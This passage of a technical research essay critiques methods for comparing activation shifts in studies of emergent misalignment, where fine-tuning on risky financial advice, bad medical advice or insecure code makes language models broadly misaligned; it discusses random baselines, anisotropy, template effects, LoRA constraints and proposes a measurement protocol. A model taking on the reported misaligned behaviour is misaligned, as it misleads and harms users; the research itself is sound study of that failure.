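| 64 | 16 | 29.5% | 2.7% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| 32 | 128 | 83.9% | 3.4% | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 128 | 26.3% | 4.4% | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The relationship at layer 32 (83.9%) is very strong for a measure that uses nothing from the fine-tuned model, and 16 components are enough to capture most of it. At layer 64 the relationship is much weaker. Going from 16 to 128 components lowers it slightly, so the smaller components do not seem to account for the missing variation there.

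Averaging over the prompt's tokens gives a weak relationship at both layers. The token-mean results also have the smallest ratio of the training components to the control, at 24.6% against 9.0%. R² can be low here even if the shifts are similar. If nearly all evaluation prompts had a reconstruction cosine close to 0.85, every shift would fit well, but there would be little variation for any curve to explain. Averaging over tokens may well have this effect by evening out differences between prompts.

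The control covers the projection fraction but not the reconstruction of the shifts. It shows that the relationship appears with the training prompts' components and not with arbitrary ones, but it doesn't test whether components from other ordinary text would work equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the plain cosine instead of the reconstruction cosine, and with enough components to explain 95% of the variance instead of a fixed 128. They describe the positive relationship at the last token as strong in these versions too. The plain cosine is the more useful check because it doesn't require choosing components for the shifts. A relationship that appeared only with the reconstruction cosine might have been an artifact of the reconstruction.

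These results don't show that resemblance between prompts causes the shifts to be similar, because other properties of a prompt could affect both measurements. For example, suppose most of the financial questions end with a question mark and the activations are read at the last token of the user's message. An evaluation prompt that also ends with a question mark would then probably have an original activation and a shift closer to the training ones than a prompt ending with a full stop would, whatever it asks. This could be tested by comparing only prompts with the same ending, or by rewording the same question with different endings.

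The abstract on the ICML page gives a different third finding, that the overlap between evaluation and training prompts, measured on the training components before fine-tuning, could explain alignment scores after fine-tuning. It does not mention activation shifts. In the full paper and the slides, the same kind of overlap explains how similar the shifts are, and a separate analysis predicts the scores from projections onto 150 random directions. The ICML abstract therefore does not support the comparison of shifts, since its claim is about the model's behaviour and the R² values above concern only its activations.

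### Adding the mean shift to the original activations

If training and evaluation shifts are similar, adding the mean training shift to the original model's activation on an evaluation prompt should bring it closer to the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, comparing the fine-tuned activations with both the original activations and the shifted ones, which they call steered activations. Steering raised the cosine similarity at layer 32 and generally did so at layer 64, with some exceptions.

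Write a for the original activation, x for the evaluation shift and μ for the mean training shift. The fine-tuned activation is a + x and the steered one is a + αμ, where α is the steering strength. The distance between them is ‖x − αμ‖, compared with ‖x‖ without steering. Steering therefore reduces the distance when

cos(x, μ) > α‖μ‖ / (2‖x‖)

With α = 1 and shifts of equal length, the cosine between the two shifts has to be above 0.5 to pass the test. If the evaluation shift is only half as long as the mean training shift, no cosine is high enough, because adding the whole mean shift overshoots even when the directions match. With a small α, almost any positive cosine passes.

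The test is therefore closely related to the plain cosine and adds little independent evidence, although the version that uses distances also accounts for length. Zhang and colleagues also measured distance, using the root-mean-square error (the distance divided by the square root of the number of coordinates). However, their statement about layer 32 is about the cosine between whole activations, which can depend mostly on the original activation.

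Suppose the original activation is (100, 0, 0), fine-tuning shifts it by (0, 3, 4), and the mean training shift is (0, 3, 0). The unsteered activation already has a cosine of 0.9988 with the fine-tuned one, and steering with the mean training shift raises this only to 0.9992. But steering also reduces the distance to the fine-tuned activation from 5 to 4, and the cosine between the two shifts is 0.6. A cosine of 0.999 after steering therefore means very little unless it is compared with the unsteered value.

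Despite its name, this experiment only compares activations. It does not generate answers from the steered ones, so it does not show how steering would change the model's behaviour. A steered activation could move most of the way towards its fine-tuned position but miss the small part of the shift that makes the answer harmful, or it could include that part and miss a larger one that affects only style.

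### What Zhang and colleagues conclude

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when all the training answers have a property in common, such as being harmful or risky, fine-tuning shifts the model in broadly shared directions that come from the answers. Nothing in the training then limits the change to the training domain. If the training examples are not diverse enough, or not separable enough in the model's activations, the model fails to learn when not to answer in the new way.

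They regard this as consistent with work by Soligo and colleagues on KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from those of the original model. This makes sense if the penalty applies to prompts outside the training domain. The model would then be penalised for giving reckless answers to ordinary questions, so it would have to use whatever distinguishes those questions from the financial ones.

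The finding about which prompts fit best gives this interpretation some support. If fine-tuning caused the same shift everywhere, resemblance to the training prompts would make no difference. It does make a difference at the last token, so the model appears to separate the two kinds of prompt somewhat, but not enough to confine the change to the training domain.

There is less evidence that the directions come from the *answers*. All three combinations use bad answers, so there's no comparison with a model trained on good ones. Sensible financial advice also has consistent properties, perhaps a certain length, a confident tone or a habit of recommending something in the first sentence. Training on it might shift activations on evaluation prompts in equally shared directions without making the model misaligned. A shared shift would then be an ordinary effect of narrow fine-tuning, and the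 open question would be how harmful shared shifts differ from harmless ones.

For another part of the paper, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on good chemistry answers and another on bad ones. Comparing shifts in those two models would be a fairly direct test, since the subject matter is the same and only the quality of the answers differs. They plan to add benign data, although they suspect that even safe narrow fine-tuning could make a model less safe elsewhere if it learns domain-specific refusals or response patterns that do not transfer cleanly to other domains.

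The authors also note that they looked at one layer at a time and used only LoRA. The restriction to LoRA matters because low-rank updates might make shifts on different prompts more alike than updating all the weights would. Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on LoRA, since *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it after full fine-tuning too. If the shifts were much less similar in those fully fine-tuned models, their similarity would be a poor explanation for the misalignment.

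The shift comparison is also limited because both of its models belong to one family, and results on related questions have not always carried over to other families. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. That experiment compares two fine-tuned models, so it does not contradict the finding that training and evaluation shifts are similar within one model.

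## What does a random-vector baseline rule out, and what does it leave open?

A random baseline replaces one side of a comparison with randomly drawn vectors or subspaces of the same dimension. If training and evaluation shifts match no better than random directions do, there is no similarity to explain. If they match better, the similarity is not due to chance, but it may still be unrelated to bad answers. In the residual stream of a large model, the similarity expected by chance is so low that nearly any two sets of real activations exceed it.

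### What chance alone gives

Take a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and d perpendicular axes that point in random directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the vector's coordinates along these axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared coordinate is 1/d on average. A subspace spanned by k of the axes therefore captures an average share of

k × (1/d) = k/d

of the vector's squared length. The projection fraction is a ratio of lengths, so its chance value is about √(k/d). The overlap between a random k-dimensional subspace and any other k-dimensional subspace is k/d on average, because the overlap score averages the captured squared length over k directions. The cosine with a single random vector averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

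The Qwen2.5 models that Zhang and colleagues used have d = 5,120, which gives these values:

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length captured, k/d | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | 0.025 |
| Typical projection fraction, √(k/d) | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.158 |

A cosine of 0.05 is thus more than three standard deviations from zero, although one vector then accounts for only 0.25% of the other's squared length. Statistical significance against random vectors is therefore very weak evidence of a large overlap.

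The value of 0.158 is the right comparison for the components alone. The reconstruction cosine also uses the mean training shift, and replacing the components with random ones leaves the mean in place. Suppose an evaluation shift and the mean training shift have equal length and a cosine of c. With k random components, the reconstruction cosine is then about

c + (k/d)(1 − c)

If c is 0.6 and k is 128, this comes to 0.61. A reconstruction cosine of 0.8 should therefore be compared with 0.61 to see what the training components add. The 0.6 from the mean needs its own baseline.

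### The overlap and its correlation with prompt similarity

A baseline can test whether the overlap between shifts is unusually large. It can also test whether the overlap correlates with another variable, such as how similarly the original model represented the prompts. A result on one question does not answer the other.

Zhang and colleagues report a random control only for the correlation. They give no random, benign or held-out value for the reconstruction cosine, so readers have to find their own baseline for judging the reported range of 0.7 to 0.9.

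The weak correlation with random projections is also partly a result of how random projections work. A random projection shortens almost every vector by nearly the same factor. At k = 128, the projection fraction of an unrelated vector has a standard deviation of about 0.010, so roughly two thirds of the values fall between 0.148 and 0.168. This narrow range alone would not force R² to zero, because R² does not depend on the range of the predictor. But the remaining variation depends mostly on the accidental angles between each activation and the random vectors, and there is no reason for it to follow a prompt's topic or format.

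The control shows that fitting a flexible curve to a few hundred points doesn't produce a high R² by itself. It doesn't rule out that random directions carry information about a prompt. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues squared each activation's projections onto 150 random directions and used the 150 squares as separate predictors in a regression. The regression explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The control adds the squares into one length, which discards most of that information.

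### Real activations crowd into few directions

The chance formulas assume that a vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations in a trained model tend to be anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others. Shifts pass through the same layers as the activations they alter, so they are likely to be anisotropic too.

The effect on the baseline can be large. Suppose that all shifts in a model, whatever their cause, lie in the same 200 of the 5,120 dimensions and are spread evenly within them. Two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces then overlap by k/200 on average. At k = 16 the overlap is 0.08, about 26 times the official chance value. At k = 128 it is 0.64, and the projection fraction is 0.8. If the mean shift were zero, the reconstruction cosine would also be 0.8, which is in the middle of the range Zhang and colleagues found. The training and evaluation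 shifts would reach that value even if they had no more in common than any two sets of shifts in that model.

The figure of 200 is only for illustration, and real vectors are not spread evenly over a fixed number of dimensions. A more general estimate starts from p₁, p₂ and so on, the shares of the total variance along each principal component. For two vectors drawn independently from the same cloud with a mean of zero,

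average squared cosine ≈ p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d²

The inverse of this sum is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the vectors effectively use. Altaf computes the same quantity for weight updates. If all 5,120 directions have equal shares, the participation ratio is 5,120 and a typical cosine is 0.014. If the participation ratio is 25, a typical cosine is 0.2. A few lines of code can compute this typical cosine from a set of shifts, and it is a much better reference than 1/√d.

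*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a case in weight space where the random baseline would have been badly misleading. Nadaf took the first update that fine-tuning on a given dataset would make to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured its cosine with the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers on unrelated questions.

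| Direction of the update | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers broken | 0.0316 |

The push from insecure code is more than 6,000 times the random-direction baseline, but harmless chat pushes slightly harder, and scrambled examples push harder still. Beating the baseline is therefore not strong evidence that insecure code pushes a model towards misalignment from the first step. Nadaf finds evidence of an effect specific to insecure code only by comparing it with the same code framed as educational, and that difference is about 7% of what the two datasets have in common.

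Altaf reached a similar conclusion by accident, after subtracting the weights of the released OLMo 2 1B base model from those of the fine-tuned checkpoint that seemed to descend from it. The two turned out to be unrelated, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. Yet the difference looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update on stable rank, which measures how evenly an update's energy is spread over directions. It scored 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for a random matrix. In Altaf's view, beating random noise is necessary but not sufficient, since the difference between any two trained matrices also beats it.

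### Prompts that all end in the same tokens

A chat template ends every prompt with the same formatting tokens. If researchers measure the shift at those tokens, any change in how the fine-tuned model handles them appears in every shift, whatever the user wrote.

Write each shift as t + u, where t is the part due to the template and u is the part due to the user's message. Suppose that the u's for different prompts are at right angles to t and to one another, so that the messages contribute nothing shared at all. The mean training shift is then close to t, because the u's average out over many prompts. The cosine between an evaluation shift and that mean is

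‖t‖ / √(‖t‖² + ‖u‖²)

The cosine is 0.71 when t and u are equally long and 0.89 when t is twice as long as u. A template effect of ordinary size could therefore produce cosines between 0.7 and 0.9 on its own, more than fifty standard deviations above the mean of the random baseline.

A constant template shift can't fully explain the results at the last token, because it would give the same reconstruction cosine at every k, and the curves Zhang and colleagues report rise steadily. We don't know how much of the match it explains. Zhang and colleagues do not test for it or for anisotropy.

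Researchers could test for a shift caused by the shared template by running both models on the template with an empty user message, or with a few hundred unrelated ones. They would then subtract the average shift at the same token from the shifts on the training and evaluation prompts. They could also measure the shift at the last token of the user's message, or give the evaluation prompts a different template from the training prompts.

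Since the template shift may itself matter for misalignment, the comparison is more informative when it reports the values both with and without t.

### Random adapters instead of random vectors

A random adapter is a fairer comparison than a random vector, which has never passed through the model. The adapter adds random corrections to the weights, and the model's own layers turn those corrections into shifts. Anisotropy, the template and the limits that a low-rank update places on the possible shifts therefore also affect the baseline.

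Nadaf used this baseline to compare three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. After removing the component common to the models, he measured how much the remaining shifts point in the same direction. This measure averaged 0.90 over 24 layers and stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 in every layer. Chance level was 0.014, but matched random adapters, which are a better baseline, reached 0.11. The measured average is therefore about 64 times chance but only about 8 times the adapter baseline.

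Part of the difference between 0.014 and 0.11 comes from the analysis. Nadaf explains that removing one shared direction from three models leaves remainders that correlate, even if the models have nothing else in common. A formula for unrelated random vectors doesn't include this effect, but random adapters show it because they go through the same procedure. Before the removal, the value was 0.16 for the random adapters and 0.90 for the real models, so the common component accounts for little of the real sharing.

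The gap between 0.90 and 0.11 is convincing evidence that the three fine-tuned models share more than they would just from having adapters of that form. But the random adapters were not trained, so they cannot rule out that three models trained on *good* advice in the same domains would share just as much.

Nadaf's figure also compares different models, so it can't serve as a baseline for comparing training and evaluation prompts within one model. To get that baseline, one would add a random adapter to the original model, run both sets of prompts, and apply the same calculation to the resulting shifts as to the real ones. If the reconstruction cosine is still 0.7, most of the similarity comes from the model and the form of the update.

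### Harmless comparisons can overlap just as much

A result can be many times larger than chance and still be unremarkable compared with another real comparison. Nadaf extracted "persona" subspaces from the original model by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one, separately in each of four domains. Each subspace has four dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times chance. Overlaps for the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so the high average was not due to a single similar pair.

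Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped by 0.801, more than 1,000 times chance. Ranking structures by overlap would put style far ahead, so the size of an overlap doesn't show how important a structure is for misalignment.

Nadaf argues that the raw comparison is unfair because the contrast between formal and casual writing looks nearly the same in medicine as in code. He instead tests whether the directions shared by the persona subspaces lie within those shared by the style subspaces. Each set of shared directions spans eight dimensions, and the overlap between them is 0.182, below the 0.30 limit he set in advance. He therefore treats persona as a separate structure with a stylistic component.

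This seems a reasonable way to separate them, but it doesn't use the random baseline. With eight dimensions, chance is about 0.0016, so the overlap of 0.182 is more than 100 times chance. Nadaf counts an overlap of 657 times chance as evidence of a shared structure and one of more than 100 times chance as evidence of mostly separate structures. Both readings are defensible, because each depends on how the overlap compares with 1 and with other real overlaps.

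Activations on different kinds of prompts show the same problem. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through an aligned model and two further fine-tuned versions of it. They compared the activations at the last generated token, averaged over layers between 65% and 90% of the way through the model. For every pair of datasets, the activation subspaces overlapped more than random subspaces would. In some cases, the mathematics subspace overlapped more with a harmful subspace than the two harmful subspaces did with each other.

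The experiment used whole activations, so its values don't carry over to shifts. But it shows why an evaluation needs a comparison set that lacks the property of interest. If the researchers had compared the overlap between the two harmful sets only with chance, they would have found it well above chance and might have concluded that the model has a subspace for harmful content.

A benign fine-tune provides this comparison for training data. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four domains and another on benign data with the same number of tokens and spread over domains. He measured how much each training run raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The bad data raised it by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the benign data by 115.2, about 90% as much.

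When the models wrote their own answers, however, a judge model rated 26.9% of the answers as broadly misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0% after training on the benign data. Most of what the log-probability measured was therefore an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. The similarity between activation shifts could also be mostly an effect that any fine-tune produces, with only a small part that matters.

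### When random vectors do too little

Random vectors are also a weak control in experiments that change activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested whether the average shift found on ordinary web text helps a model with its fine-tuning data. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of that shift with the original model's and measured how much the loss changed.

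They rejected random vectors as a baseline because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction. Replacing the activation along such a direction would then have almost no effect, and any direction the model does use would look important by comparison. Instead, they ran the original model on chat data and subtracted the activations at two randomly chosen token positions. Because the model produced both activations, their difference probably lies among the directions that later layers use.

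Across a sample of 64 of these differences, the average effect on the loss was generally close to zero, and purely random vectors had even smaller effects. In all three models tested, the average shift had a clearly larger effect on the fine-tuning data than these differences, which are the harder baseline to beat.

Using differences between real activations as a baseline changed the interpretation of one model's results on ordinary text. Removing the average shift from Gemma 3 1B slightly raised the loss, but doing the same with the baseline differences raised it by a comparable amount, so the increase may not mean that the shift helped the model with general text. The researchers attribute this to how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations overall, which made replacing them along any direction disruptive. A random-vector baseline would have been less likely to show that the increase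 wasn't specific to the average shift.

The same substitution works for overlaps and needs no training. It replaces the evaluation shifts with differences between the original model's activations on pairs of unrelated prompts, at the same token position, and reconstructs those differences from the training shifts' mean and components. This baseline accounts for activations being concentrated in a few directions, but not for shifts being concentrated in different directions, as they may be.

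Nadaf acknowledges a related weakness in his experiments, where he removes the persona subspace from the model's activations during training. His control removes a random subspace that matches the persona subspace in rank but not in its share of the residual stream. A random four-dimensional subspace holds only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it changes the activation very little.

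The opposite error is to dismiss a direction because its overlap is at chance level. Ponkshe and colleagues projected the weight update from harmful fine-tuning onto the strongest directions of the update that had originally aligned the model. As controls, they also projected it onto randomly chosen directions from the alignment update and onto directions from a random matrix. All three projections kept about the same share of the harmful update's energy, so this measure did not distinguish the strongest alignment directions from the controls.

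Yet the strongest directions affected behaviour more than the controls did. When the projection kept a quarter of the directions in Llama 2 7B, the model scored 2.34 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.91 for both controls and 1.74 before harmful fine-tuning. The same directions also made useful updates more effective, so they do not seem specific to harm. Measuring overlap would not have revealed their effect on behaviour.

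### Training again with the signal removed

The most direct way to test whether an overlap depends on a property of the training data is to remove that property and train again. Altaf did this with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the one marked as better. In the control, he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The prompts and answers stayed the same, but the markings no longer contained a consistent preference to learn.

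The control performed at chance, as intended, choosing the better answer in 51% of the pairs held back from training. The model trained on real preferences chose the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run 74%. Altaf then compared the 16 strongest directions of the weight updates, along with those from other kinds of fine-tuning.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
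| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Instructions, Wikipedia or code, different data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Instructions, Wikipedia or code, same kind of data, other seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Preference training, real against half-swapped | 0.27 | not tested |
| Preference training, two seeds | 0.28 | not tested |

The two runs with real preferences overlap about seven times as much as expected by chance, but the half-swapped control overlaps with the real run almost as much. At this strength of training, nearly all the overlap seems to come from what the real and swapped runs have in common, such as the starting model, the text and the training procedure, and little from what the runs learned about good and bad answers.

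The comparison is not quite clean. The half-swapped run used the same pairs as the real run, whereas the second-seed run also used a different sample of data. If using the same text raises the overlap, this difference could hide a modest contribution from the preferences themselves. The control also keeps the correct labels for half the pairs. A swapped run on the second sample would help show whether the preferences contribute. These results come from weight updates in full fine-tuning of one small model, so they can't be used to predict the overlap between activation shifts.

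The table also shows why a comparison needs an upper reference, here the overlap between updates from repeated training on the same kind of data. Updates from different data overlap by roughly four to six times chance in both models, but this is around 70% of the repeated-training overlap in Qwen and less than 40% in SmolLM2 (about a quarter when the repeated-training overlap is 0.51).

The chance value for 16 directions is 16 divided by the number of rows, so it varies between matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is 0.018 for a matrix with 896 rows and 0.125 for one with 128 rows. A 128-row matrix can therefore exceed the average chance value of 0.04 across matrices by chance alone.

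### How high could the similarity be?

For activation shifts, the natural upper reference is a set of training prompts that were not used to compute the mean and principal components. With 6,000 training prompts, for example, one can compute the mean and components from 4,800 and reconstruct the shifts on the other 1,200. Components always fit the vectors they were computed from somewhat too well, so using all 6,000 prompts for both steps would set the reference too high.

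An evaluation reconstruction cosine of 0.80 is close to the best we could expect if the held-out training prompts reach 0.85, but it leaves a good deal unexplained if they reach 0.99. Evaluation prompts can also score higher than the held-out training prompts, because varied training prompts can be harder to reconstruct than simple evaluation prompts.

With a baseline and an upper reference, one can calculate how far the result lies between them:

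relative similarity = (evaluation value − baseline) / (held-out value − baseline)

If the evaluation value is 0.80 and the held-out value is 0.85, the relative similarity is 0.93 against a random baseline of 0.16. If a benign fine-tune of the same model gives 0.70 and is used as the baseline instead, the same two values give a relative similarity of 0.67.

### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | If the real overlap is clearly higher, it does not come merely from | Still possible |
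|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Accidental alignment in a space with many dimensions | Anisotropy, the template, any effect of fine-tuning |
| Differences between real activations | The crowding of the model's activations into few directions | Directions that all shifts share |
| Matched random adapter | The model's layers and the form of the update | Anything that training on real text produces |
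| Unrelated prompts, such as web text, in the same fine-tuned model | A shift that occurs on all text | A shift common to all chat questions |
| Shuffled pairs (training again with answers mismatched or preferences swapped) | The words in the training data and the amount of training | Other properties of correctly matched answers, such as their tone |
| Benign fine-tune on the same prompts | Learning a narrow task in that domain | Differences in style between the good and bad answers |
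| Other seed, for both the real and the benign fine-tune | Chance variation between training runs | Any cause that affects every run |
| Held-out training prompts | Nothing, since this is the upper reference | – |

Unlike the other baselines, unrelated prompts test whether the shared shift is specific to prompts that resemble the training data. If web text shifts in the same directions as the evaluation prompts, the shift isn't specific to such prompts, but it is still real and may still affect the answers.

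### A protocol for comparing shifts

The first five steps need only the original and fine-tuned models, and the next two need further adapters or training runs.

1. Choose the layers, token positions and values of k before looking at the results. Set aside a fifth of the training prompts, and compute the mean and principal components from the rest.
2. For the evaluation prompts and the held-out training prompts, report the lengths of the shifts, the plain cosine with the training mean, and the reconstruction cosine for every k from zero upwards.
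3. Calculate the chance values, both with the training mean kept and with the mean replaced as well. Draw many random subspaces. A single draw remains a single draw however many prompts one tests on it, a limitation that Nadaf notes in his own random controls.
4. Repeat the reconstruction with differences between real activations and with shifts on unrelated text. Calculate the participation ratio of the shifts.
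5. Subtract the average shift that the template produces, and repeat the measurement at the last token of the user's own text. Report the results before and after subtraction.
6. Add several random adapters to the original model, each with the same rank as the real one and scaled to produce shifts of similar length. Put their shifts through steps 1 and 2.
7. Fine-tune the original model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and number of steps, and then on the original answers matched to the wrong prompts. Repeat the real and benign runs with at least one other seed. If only one of these is affordable, the benign run is probably the most useful.
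8. Report the relative similarity for each baseline, with the spread over training runs as well as over prompts.
9. Test any correlation with prompt similarity separately. Replace the training prompts' components with components from an equally large set of ordinary prompts, which is a harder test than random vectors, and compare only prompts with the same ending and similar length.

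## Why would training on one set of prompts shift activations on another?

Every prompt passes through the same weight matrices, so a weight change from training on one prompt can also change the activations on others. The size of this effect depends on how similar the two prompts' activations are at the input to the changed matrix. For a single linear layer, a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

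### One linear layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input activation a by a matrix W to produce the output y = Wa. At each training step, backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies aⱼ and affects only yᵢ, so its gradient is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product gaᵀ.

Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηgaᵀ from the matrix. Write u = −ηg for the direction in which the step pushes the output. After T steps, the matrix is

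W = W₀ + u₁a₁ᵀ + u₂a₂ᵀ + … + u_T a_Tᵀ

and the output on a new input e has shifted by

(W − W₀)e = u₁⟨a₁, e⟩ + u₂⟨a₂, e⟩ + … + u_T⟨a_T, e⟩

The shift on a new input combines directions set by training, each weighted by the similarity between the new input and the corresponding training input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this result to work on simple networks in the 1960s. It describes the trained layer as a memory that holds every training input together with its error signal, and notes that an input at right angles to all the training inputs gets no shift.

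Take two training inputs, a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 0), with pushes u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1, 1). A new input e = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has inner products of 0.6 and 0.8 with them, so its shift is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 1) = (1.4, 0.8)

The input (0.06, 0.08, 0.995) is just as long but points almost entirely along the third coordinate, which is zero in both training inputs. Its shift is (0.14, 0.08), in the same direction but a tenth of the size.

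The direction of the shift can also change if the new input resembles the training inputs in different proportions. For e = (0.8, −0.6, 0), the shift is (0.2, −0.6), which has a cosine of −0.14 with the mean training shift of (1, 0.5). This could not happen if both training inputs pushed the output in the same direction. The more similar the pushes are, the less the proportions matter, and the pushes may well be quite similar in a dataset where every answer is reckless in a similar tone.

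Real activations also tend to share a large mean, which makes unrelated prompts more similar than their topics suggest. Suppose every input to the layer is a common vector of length 10 plus a deviation of length 3 at right angles to it. The inner product between any two inputs is then 100 plus a number between −9 and 9. Even the least similar prompt gets 91% of the shift that the common vector alone would produce. If no other factor mattered, fine-tuning would add nearly the same vector on every prompt. The projection fraction that Zhang and colleagues use to measure prompt similarity would not capture this effect, because it subtracts the training mean first.

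In a language model, the training inputs in the sum are activations at token positions, and many of those positions are in the answers. The loss covers only the answer tokens. In the last layer, the MLP's output at a position affects only the prediction of the next token, so this MLP gets error signals at the final prompt token and in the answer, but not at earlier prompt tokens. Earlier layers also get error signals at those tokens, through attention from later positions. The activations on an evaluation prompt could therefore shift because they resemble those on the training answers, even if they have little in common with those on the training prompts.

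### From the size of a shift to its direction

Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning would change the model's behaviour on evaluation prompts in similar ways to its behaviour on training prompts, and that the size of the change would be related to how much the prompts' activations overlapped beforehand. The one-layer formula supports the claim about size, but they measured the correlation between overlap and the direction of the shift. In the example above, the shifts for inputs (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.06, 0.08, 0.995) both have a cosine of 0.998 with the mean training shift, although the training inputs' span contains all of the first input and only a tenth of the second's length. Under the formula alone, overlap and direction would not be correlated across these two prompts.

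The two findings fit together if something else also moves the activations. Write an evaluation shift as a common part, whose length s grows with prompt similarity, plus a remainder of length n at right angles to it. The cosine between the whole shift and the common direction is

s / √(s² + n²)

If n stays at 0.3, the cosine changes with s as follows:

| Length of the common part, s | Cosine with the common direction |
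|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |

The remainder determines most of the shift's direction when the common part is short, and has little effect on it when the common part is long. As the common part grows, the cosine rises quickly at first and then levels off, like the curve Zhang and colleagues found, though some levelling off was to be expected anyway.

In a deep model, the remainder can come from many sources. Fine-tuning changes many matrices, and a prompt's inputs may hardly resemble the training data's at one matrix but resemble some of them at another. Changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, so even an unchanged matrix produces a different output. Attention also mixes in changes from the prompt's other tokens, and those changes vary between prompts.

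Part of the correlation could also arise because the reconstruction cosine depends on the evaluation shift's length. If the mean training shift is (0.8, 0.6) and the only principal component kept is (1, 0), shrinking an evaluation shift of (0.8, 0.6) to a tenth of its length lowers its reconstruction cosine from 1 to 0.70. This can't explain the whole correlation, because the correlation also appears with the plain cosine.

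A better test would split each evaluation shift into the part along the mean training shift and the remainder, then plot the length of each against prompt overlap. If prompt similarity mainly controls the size of the shift, the first part should grow with overlap while the second stays about the same. If the second part shrinks as overlap grows, similarity affects the direction in some other way.

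### What LoRA forces

LoRA makes some overlap between training and evaluation shifts unavoidable, whether the adapter is trained on good advice, random text or anything else. If the input x to an adapted matrix is held fixed, the adapter changes the output by BAx. This change always lies in the column space of B, which has at most r dimensions for a rank-r adapter. At rank 1, B is a single column b, so the changes on any two prompts are multiples of b and have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. At rank 32, the changes all lie in the same 32-dimensional subspace. If the training shifts at that output fill the subspace, 32 principal components will reconstruct every evaluation shift perfectly.

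LoRA also changes the measure of similarity. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at the first step, and only B moves. As long as A stays close to its random starting value, the shift on a new input is approximately

u₁⟨Aa₁, Ae⟩ + u₂⟨Aa₂, Ae⟩ + … + u_T⟨Aa_T, Ae⟩

With LoRA, the inner products compare the inputs after A has compressed them to r coordinates, which preserves inner products only roughly. For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, a suitably scaled random A of rank 32 gives an inner product that is zero on average but has a standard deviation of about 1/√32, or 0.18. An input that would get no shift from full fine-tuning can therefore get a noticeable one from LoRA.

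The restriction on the output weakens as the number of adapted layers grows. In each layer, the last matrix in the attention part and the last matrix in the MLP write directly to the residual stream. If both have rank-32 adapters, they can add up to 64 new directions per layer, which makes up to 2,048 by layer 32 and 4,096 by layer 64. The residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, so little restriction remains by layer 64. If shifts were spread evenly over these directions, 128 unrelated components would give a typical projection fraction of 0.25 at layer 32 and 0.18 at layer 64, compared with 0.16 in the whole space.

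However, an adapter may rely on far fewer directions than its rank allows. If only four per matrix mattered, the shifts would occupy 256 dimensions at layer 32 and 512 at layer 64, and the two typical projection fractions would be 0.71 and 0.50. Forced overlap would then be large, and it would be larger at layer 32 than at layer 64, as the measured similarity is. These figures cover only what the adapters write directly. Adapted matrices that change attention patterns or feed into a nonlinear function also affect the residual stream, and those effects aren't confined to any column space of B, so the real restriction is probably looser.

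Fully fine-tuning the same model on the same data, without LoRA, would remove the cap, and the curves over k could then be compared. If the similarity fell sharply, the cap would account for much of it. If it stayed the same, the training itself must have produced similar directions, which is possible because the sum of outer products has few output directions whenever the pushes u_t are alike. Repeating the LoRA runs at ranks 1, 8 and 64 would take less compute, and overlap that comes from the cap should fall as the rank rises.

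### From one layer to the whole model

For a single layer, the sum remains exact over many steps as long as each aₜ and uₜ is the one that occurred at step t. But each push depends on the steps before it, so the sum can describe the training run only after it has happened. The runs in which Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule took about 300 steps, enough for the later pushes to differ a lot from the early ones. Attention and nonlinear functions are a bigger obstacle, because with them the change in a deep model's output is no longer a sum of fixed vectors with one inner product each.

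The neural tangent kernel extends the idea of similarity to a whole network. A small change Δθ in the weights changes an output f(x) by about ⟨∇f(x), Δθ⟩, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. Training on another input x′ moves the weights along −∇f(x′), multiplied by the learning rate and by how the loss depends on the output. The effect on x is therefore proportional to

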